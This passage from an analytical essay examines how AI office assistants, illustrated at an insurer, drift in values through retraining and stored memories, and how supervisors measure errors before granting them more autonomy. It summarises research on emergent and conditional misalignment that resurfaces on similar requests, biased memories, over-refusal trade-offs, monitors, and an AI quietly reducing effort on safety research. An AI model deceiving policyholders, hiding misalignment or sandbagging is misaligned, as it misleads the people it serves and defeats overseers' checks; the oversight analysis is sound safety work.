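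Distance means how differently the two models rate the possible next words, and λ (lambda) sets how much it counts. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that distance, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much a model would forget. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between distance and forgetting across its models and tasks, which would account for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. Keeping the distance small helps, but a small change of the wrong kind can still do harm.

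Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the two approaches directly. They mixed 500 safety examples into each task's 5,000 ordinary ones. In one version, they trained the model to give the recommended answers to the safety examples, and in another, they trained it to match the original model's word probabilities on them. The table gives averages over three of the six orders.

| Training | Mistral: harmful requests obeyed | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests obeyed | Llama: harmless requests refused |
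|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With recommended answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Staying close to the original | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

The harmless requests in the table are ones that sound dangerous. Recommended answers made Mistral much safer but almost useless for such requests, and an underwriter who asks how arsonists avoid detection would soon stop using it. Staying close to the original model preserved its conduct, including its faults, so this method is only as good as the model's values at release. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests helped somewhat. In two orders with Mistral, it lowered needless refusals by 11 to 15 points but let through 1 to 6 points more harm.

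The same methods also reduce the spread of a bad lesson. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained models on subtly harmful code and advice while trying several defences. Their best method overall selects ordinary, well-behaved answers that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give. Each candidate gets a score:

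score = (loss of misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / loss of the aligned model

leaving out a small correction. If an answer has a loss of 3 for misaligned models and 1 for the aligned model, it scores 2. An answer that both find equally likely scores 0 and teaches the model little about good character. Adding high-scoring answers equal to only 5% of the data cut emergent misalignment by 94.3% on average. The distance penalty also worked well, but with it the model could not learn a kind of arithmetic in which familiar symbols had new meanings. It did learn to answer questions in Faroese, so the limit may affect only lessons that contradict what the model already knows. Some of an insurer's most valuable local lessons do exactly that, for instance when "good housekeeping" means something stricter there than elsewhere.

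The answers Kaczér and colleagues selected had almost no effect on the narrow bad lesson. The model still gave harmful legal advice about as often as before, and stopped misbehaving only in other areas. At the insurer with the misleading letters, the assistant would become honest with the senior underwriter but keep misleading policyholders, and only better letters would fix that. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes removing the training examples that push a model furthest from its safety training, but an example of a small favour to a broker might not push it far enough to be removed.

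Wang and colleagues retrained their misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misaligned answers almost disappeared. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that harmless data, whether mixed in from the start or used in later training, can hide the problem instead of removing it. The misconduct returned when a request resembled the original bad examples. An insurer that tested its retrained assistant only with general questions about honesty might therefore miss misconduct in its letters about exclusions. Checking the model's internal features could help, since Wang and colleagues saw the malicious feature strengthen when just 5% of the data was bad, before any misconduct appeared in their tests.

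A great advantage of keeping lessons in readable memory is that deleting them removes their effects. In Shao and colleagues' tests of habits learned from past ratings, models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average with the memories and in none without them. Telling the models to treat the memories as references and decide for themselves was not enough, as it lowered the rate only to 51.4%.

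It is hard to know what to delete. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that biased memories led agents to choose worse settings for their tools 38% to 83% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. For example, a note that the senior underwriter likes quick answers might lead the assistant to search two years of claims instead of ten. Repeated summarising can also change the strength of a recorded preference, according to *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026). A note saying "skip the inspection if we saw the site last month" could become "avoid inspections".

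Software can do some of the checking. *DriftGuard* (2026) runs an agent's next steps with and without a memory, then compares the actions and their consequences. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor examines what the assistant has retrieved before the assistant answers. The monitor caught 97% of the violations in the medical practice and 98% at the registrar, but judging by its overall scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. That might be tolerable if a warning only makes the assistant answer without its memory.

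### Drift or professional ethics

None of these methods can determine whether a change in values is a mistake. Fire underwriters have to discuss how owners set fires and disguise them, so an assistant that stopped refusing its colleagues' questions about this would be learning the job. It should also learn to refuse some new things. A model trained to be helpful might tell a worried shopkeeper how much her neighbour received for a similar claim, but underwriters learn to keep that confidential. They also learn to decline a likeable applicant when other policyholders would pay for the risk. An assistant whose values could not change at all could not learn this part of the profession.

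A useful sign is whether the office could explain its reason to the people affected. Actuaries who depart from a standard have to disclose why. The senior underwriter could tell anyone why she waives the sprinkler clause when there is an approved cabinet, but she could not comfortably tell other brokers why one of them never faces an inspection. The change should also apply only where its reason does. If the assistant discusses arson with a fraud investigator and then helps an owner plan a fire, it has stopped refusing without learning the ethics that justified relaxing the refusal.

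The assistant's own explanation won't settle the question, as *Shallow Beliefs* showed. The assistant may also change how much effort it makes without explaining why. In November 2026, OpenAI reported a gap in effort on safety research that grew during reinforcement learning. A junior professional who objects to an instruction can say so, but quietly doing the work badly is misconduct even when the objection is sound.

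The senior underwriter sees more of the assistant's work than anyone else, but she is unlikely to notice a habit it learned from her. Comparing the assistant with a frozen copy of its first version would show what had changed, but not whether the change was an improvement, because its developer knew little about insurance. Underwriters from other companies could recognise a bad habit particular to her company, but would be less help with one the whole profession shared. In the twentieth century, many American insurers refused or restricted cover in neighbourhoods because of the residents' race. An assistant that learned faithfully from them would have learned to do the same, while one that kept its original values might have objected.

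The people insurers turned away saw that wrong more clearly than most underwriters did. An insurer could therefore ask a panel that includes outside underwriters and a policyholder representative to review disputed changes, comparing the old and new decisions without knowing which is which. It could also set a few rules that no correction can change, such as those against deceiving policyholders or hiding work from a supervisor. If the panel splits on anything else, the insurer needs to decide its policy openly before the next update, or whatever the system learns in that update will become the policy by default.

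## Whether supervisors can tell when an AI has earned more responsibility

After an insurer decides which changes in its assistant are acceptable, someone must still decide how much work the assistant may do alone. Supervisors can decide this for junior doctors one activity at a time, using levels like ten Cate's. Weber and Taneja propose something similar for AI in the Digital Apprentice, their design that stores corrections in a memory first and adds them to the model's weights only later, if at all.

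### A promotion rule

In this design, a system has a separate tier for each skill, so an assistant could renew policies for small shops by itself while still only drafting recommendations on liability cover.

| Tier | What the system may do | What the supervisor does | In an underwriting office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Study people's work and form hypotheses, but produce nothing | Discusses what the system has inferred | The assistant reads the senior underwriter's files and emails |
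| Sandbox | Write isolated drafts | Reviews every draft before it takes effect | It drafts a renewal, which she compares with her own |
| Draft | Prepare work that is ready to go out | Approves each piece before it has any outside effect | It prepares the renewal, and she releases it to the broker |
| Autonomous | Do the work alone, under continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions | It renews the policy and tells the broker |

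To move from observing to the sandbox, a system needs only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. Later promotions depend on the correction rate, ρ (rho), which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The software calculates it over a window, a fixed number of consecutive outputs for one skill. If ρₜ is the rate in the latest window, the system moves up only if

ρₜ < ρₜ₋₃ and ρₜ ≤ the limit and enough outputs pass the quality test and a person has approved

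The first condition is a lower correction rate than three windows earlier, and the second is a rate that is low in absolute terms. The quality test applies only if the organisation has a validated way to score outputs. The last condition is a recorded human approval, so the system can't promote itself.

Suppose each window is 50 renewals and the limit on corrections is 5%. The senior underwriter corrects nine renewals in the first window, then six, four and two in the next three. The correction rate has fallen from 18% to 4%, so the assistant meets both conditions on corrections. The underwriter's manager can now decide whether to approve.

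The system drops a tier automatically, without anyone's approval, if its correction rate rises above a separate limit or its cases become too unfamiliar. It must then meet the whole promotion rule again to move back up. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because a late demotion may leave policyholders with the wrong cover, while a late promotion wastes some of the office's time.

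Corrections can also rise because the supervisor has changed. If the senior underwriter has become stricter after a bad year of fires, Weber and Taneja would have the assistant observe her more and collect new examples. If the assistant has got worse, they would restore an earlier version and review its work more often. If the insurer has changed its standards, they would rescore past work under the new ones.

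Their pilot did not test the promotion rule. It used one openly available collection of a professional's material, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition. One language model, Qwen, wrote the answers, and another, Gemma, scored them from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as whether the advice was practical. The average score was 0.717 when the system only searched the material, and 0.957 when the material was first turned into explicit guides to the expert's method and style. When the prompts moved to a new topic, the average fell to 0.930 and the score for practical advice fell to 0.770. Combining several differently framed answers raised the average to 0.957 and the score for practical advice to 0.905.

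The AI judge assigned the scores before any person had checked the answers. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals or significance tests, and both work at Pheo, a company with a commercial interest in such products. The pilot illustrates how software can track quality and change its approach, but it gives no evidence that a system promoted under this rule would be safe.

An assistant can also satisfy the rule by luck. Suppose it isn't improving and its true correction rate stays at 10%. In windows of 50, its latest window will still be better than the one three earlier about 43% of the time. It will meet the 5% limit less often, in about 11% of windows, but has roughly a 76% chance of doing so at least once in twelve windows. Whoever approves a promotion should therefore look at the whole record. The requirement to improve can also block a good assistant that has never needed a correction,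 because its correction rate cannot fall any further.

### What a low correction rate can hide

A supervisor corrects only the errors she notices. Leaving aside needless corrections,

correction rate = error rate × catch rate

where the catch rate is the share of errors that the reviewer finds. If the assistant makes errors in 10% of renewals and the senior underwriter's catch rate falls from 80% to 30%, the correction rate falls from 8% to 3%. The promotion rule would count her inattention as the assistant's progress. Weber and Taneja recognise this danger and recommend monitoring how carefully reviewers work.

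Small samples add to the problem. Suppose she reviews 50 renewals and corrects none. The highest correction rate p that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 5.8%

If a supervisor finds no errors in 50 renewals, the AI's error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, even if she catches every error. If she catches only 40% of errors, the rate could be as high as 5.8% ÷ 0.4, or about 15%, which is roughly one error in every seven renewals.

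The correction rate also counts a clumsy sentence the same as a missing fire clause. Serious errors are rarer, so showing that they are rare enough takes much more evidence. To be 95% confident that fewer than one renewal in 1,000 contains a serious error, the insurer would need about 3,000 in a row with none found, even if the reviewer caught every serious error. If the reviewer caught 40% of them, the insurer would need about 7,500 renewals, which would take an office that handles 40 a week more than three years.

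### How often reviewers miss errors

A catch rate of 40% is realistic. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used an AI agent to write six short programs. In two of them, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed just 28 of 71 such errors, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

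Confidence was therefore almost useless as a sign that the work was sound. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although fixing an error itself takes time. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors and beginners fixed 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

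A visible failure made people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors in tasks that came right after one where the checks had failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught only one of 11. These numbers are small, but they fit what one user told the researchers in an earlier interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A rule that promotes an AI after a run of good work will therefore often rely on reviews done while the reviewers' attention was fading.

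Doctors miss errors in AI drafts too. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI replies to 18 patient messages. Four replies contained errors. According to epocrates, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error.

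Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An insurer whose software lets reviewers accept a draft with one click but requires a form for each correction will record a low correction rate for almost any assistant.

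Reviewers may do better when the work is their own. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. A senior underwriter who has to explain her losses should check more carefully than an online worker, though the doctors in Biro's simulation were also doing a familiar task.

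Human review can still remove most errors. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites research in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But omissions are particularly hard to catch, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. If the assistant's summary leaves out the furniture workshop's evening classes, nothing in the draft will look wrong.

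Reviewers may also run out of time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that AI could produce more work than humans can oversee long before that work becomes too difficult for experts to understand, and concludes that approval without comprehension is meaningless. If the senior underwriter has 30 seconds for each renewal, her approval mostly shows that the renewal looked normal.

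### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Weber and Taneja recommend "periodic seeded checks" but do not explain how to run them. The insurer could take some correct drafts, put one known error in each, and mix them with the ordinary work. One draft might lack a necessary sprinkler clause, and another might give the wrong age for a roof.

Suppose the senior underwriter catches eight of 20 planted errors and, over the same period, corrects six of 200 ordinary drafts. Her estimated catch rate is 40%, so

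error rate ≈ (6/200) ÷ (8/20) = 3% ÷ 40% = 7.5%

About 15 of the 200 drafts were therefore wrong, and she probably missed nine of them. The insurer could base its promotion rule on this estimated error rate instead of the correction rate, so that it doesn't mistake a supervisor's inattention for improvement in the assistant. In the earlier example, where her catch rate fell from 80% to 30%, the estimate would stay at 10% and the insurer would not promote the assistant.

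Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. If the senior underwriter catches eight of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, which would put the assistant's error rate between about 5% and 16%. Allowing for chance in the six corrections would widen that range further. Catching 40 out of 100 would narrow the catch rate to between 30% and 50% and the error rate to between 6% and 10%, but the senior underwriter would then be reviewing one planted draft for every two real ones.

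The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of silent errors that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. An insurer that planted only obvious errors would greatly overestimate how well its reviewers catch real ones. It would do better to base planted errors on real mistakes that surfaced later through complaints or audits, though these exclude mistakes that nobody has discovered yet.

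Staff have to intercept every planted error before it reaches a customer and keep it out of the assistant's memory and training data. The underwriters should know that the insurer plants errors, though not where. Knowing this may make them more careful, in which case the measured catch rate will hold only while the insurer keeps planting errors.

Telling reviewers what they missed may also help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three programs before they wrote the other three, and the share of silent errors fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of the gain. The participants' confidence hardly changed, so an insurer should measure whether its underwriters have become more careful instead of relying on the underwriters' own opinion.

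### How reliably supervisors judge trainees

A person has to approve each increase in an AI's responsibility, but research on medical training suggests that one supervisor's approval is weak evidence of readiness. Ryan, Gielissen and colleagues, in *How well do workplace-based assessments support summative entrustment decisions*, analysed 53,565 assessments of medical students at seven institutions. In 59 of 77 analyses, differences between students explained less than 10% of the variation in ratings. The rest would include differences between assessors, differences between cases, and chance.

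A simplified formula shows how many ratings this calls for. If students account for a share v of the variation in single ratings, the reliability of an average of n ratings is

reliability = v / (v + (1 − v)/n)

If v is 10%, it takes 21 ratings to reach a reliability of 0.7, the minimum that Ryan and colleagues considered acceptable. Across their analyses, the median number of ratings needed was 60, and some analyses required more than 560. They concluded that the ratings could be useful as feedback but were not consistently reliable enough for high-stakes decisions. Few junior underwriters will ever receive 60 formal assessments of one activity, but an AI assistant could receive them in a week if several underwriters rated its recommendations on the same set of cases.

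Supervisors also differ in how much responsibility they like to give. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* describes a range from micromanagers, who leave trainees badly prepared to work alone, to minimalists, who leave them unsafe and overwhelmed. If an AI assistant's responsibility depended on how often it was corrected, it would stay in the sandbox with an underwriter who reworded every letter and advance quickly with one who seldom read them. An insurer could detect this by placing identical copies of the assistant with both underwriters, since any lasting difference would have to come from the supervisors or their cases.

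A training programme's ratings of a doctor may not predict patient outcomes, even at the end of training. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covered 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays. Doctors with high final ratings had no better patient outcomes than those with low ones. But patients of doctors in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days, and 9.3% less likely to be readmitted, than patients of those in the bottom quarter.

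All of these doctors had finished their training, so the study cannot show whether supervisors recognise trainees who aren't ready. It does suggest that an insurer should test the assistant on cases it has never seen as well as ask the senior underwriter's opinion. The weakness of such a test is that it gives the assistant no real responsibility. *The Reliability of Rater Variability*, a commentary on medical assessment, raises the question of what it means to entrust someone in a simulation. An underwriter who wrongly approves an old application in a replay will not have to explain a claim.

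### Who will supervise later

All of these checks need people who can recognise a bad decision without the assistant's help. The most direct evidence on whether using AI weakens such skills comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. They look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI software can highlight suspicious areas on their screens. Spotting a growth is a narrower skill than professional judgment, but it is easier to measure.

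*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months afterwards. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In another study, doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when they used this kind of AI, which may explain the fall.

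The study was observational, and the patients before and after differed somewhat. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences but did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. Workload may have mattered too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, found no direct evidence of lost clinical skill outside this study, which it called an early signal.

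A later Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
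|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. The two studies may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. This would not reassure an insurer that uses its assistant every day, because its underwriters would be in the same position as the Polish doctors. The Norwegian trial also used a less established measure, and some of the inexperienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last period.

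AI may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors trained with AI and three trained without it. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor performed after training, all without AI, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The researchers suggest that the doctors trained with AI had learned from its frequent alerts to look more thoroughly. But each group had only three doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

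These trainees still did the colonoscopies themselves, whereas an AI office assistant may take over the whole task. In *The professional judgment gap*, Runyon (2026) reports a warning from Hidenori Tanaka, an AI researcher at Harvard and NTT Research, that companies are using AI most heavily for the entry-level work from which people learn judgment. This is an expert's opinion, but it fits what Beane observed among surgical trainees. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) adds some evidence from education, citing a study in which students with generative AI did better during practice but then, on an exam taken without it, scored 17% worse than students who had never used it.

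An insurer's AI assistant will probably first master renewing policies for small shops, which is also where junior underwriters start. If the assistant takes over that work, juniors lose the practice, and the insurer may not notice for a decade, when its senior underwriters retire and their successors have approved thousands of drafts but made few decisions. The insurer could reserve some renewals for juniors and have them decide before they see the assistant's draft. Juniors could also practise on drafts with planted errors. Both measures take time that the insurer bought the assistant to save, so managers would have to protect that time when the office is busy.

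### Entrusting a person and entrusting a system

An assistant's weights may change within days of a promotion, while a junior underwriter will stay much the same. The promotion rule counts outputs for each skill regardless of which version produced them, so a new version could inherit a tier that an older one earned. Restarting the count after each retraining would fix this. Changes to the assistant's memory are harder to handle, because an assistant that stores corrections within hours may never produce 50 renewals with the same notes. The insurer could freeze both weights and notes for one window, promote that version, and put later changes through its approval procedure.

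When many offices use copies of one AI assistant, they can all have the same problem at once. Suppose 500 offices each promote a junior underwriter, and each junior has an independent 2% chance of having misunderstood an important rule. About ten offices will have a problem. If the offices instead promote copies of one assistant that has a 2% chance of the same misunderstanding, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 2% chance that all 500 will have the problem. Insurers already avoid covering too many buildings in one flood zone for the same reason. Agreement between copies also doesn't show that they are right, because they share the same blind spots.

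A junior who doesn't understand a case may hesitate or ask an odd question, while the assistant's draft can read just as smoothly when it is wrong. So the insurer has to test whether the assistant refers difficult cases to a supervisor, for example by planting some among the routine renewals. But an assistant is easier to assess than a person in some ways, because the insurer can give it the same application twice with one fact changed. The insurer can also demote the assistant without harming anyone's pay or morale.

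Once the assistant works alone, the supervisor sees only exceptions, so the correction rate will be low whatever the quality of the work. The insurer therefore needs to keep auditing a random sample. Suppose an office handles 40 renewals a week and audits 5% of them, and its auditors catch 40% of the errors in the renewals they check. If an update raises the error rate from 2% to 10%, the office will take 12 or 13 weeks on average to catch an error from the new version. By then, about 50 faulty renewals will have gone out.

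Identical copies are an advantage here if somebody collects the audits centrally. Across 500 offices, the number of errors caught would jump from about eight a week to 40, so the insurer could spot the problem in the first week. By then, the assistant would have issued about 2,000 faulty renewals. If the insurer gave the new version to only ten offices at first, it would need about ten weeks to see a clear difference. Audits would have caught roughly eight errors by then, instead of the expected one or two, and the assistant would have issued about 400 faulty renewals.
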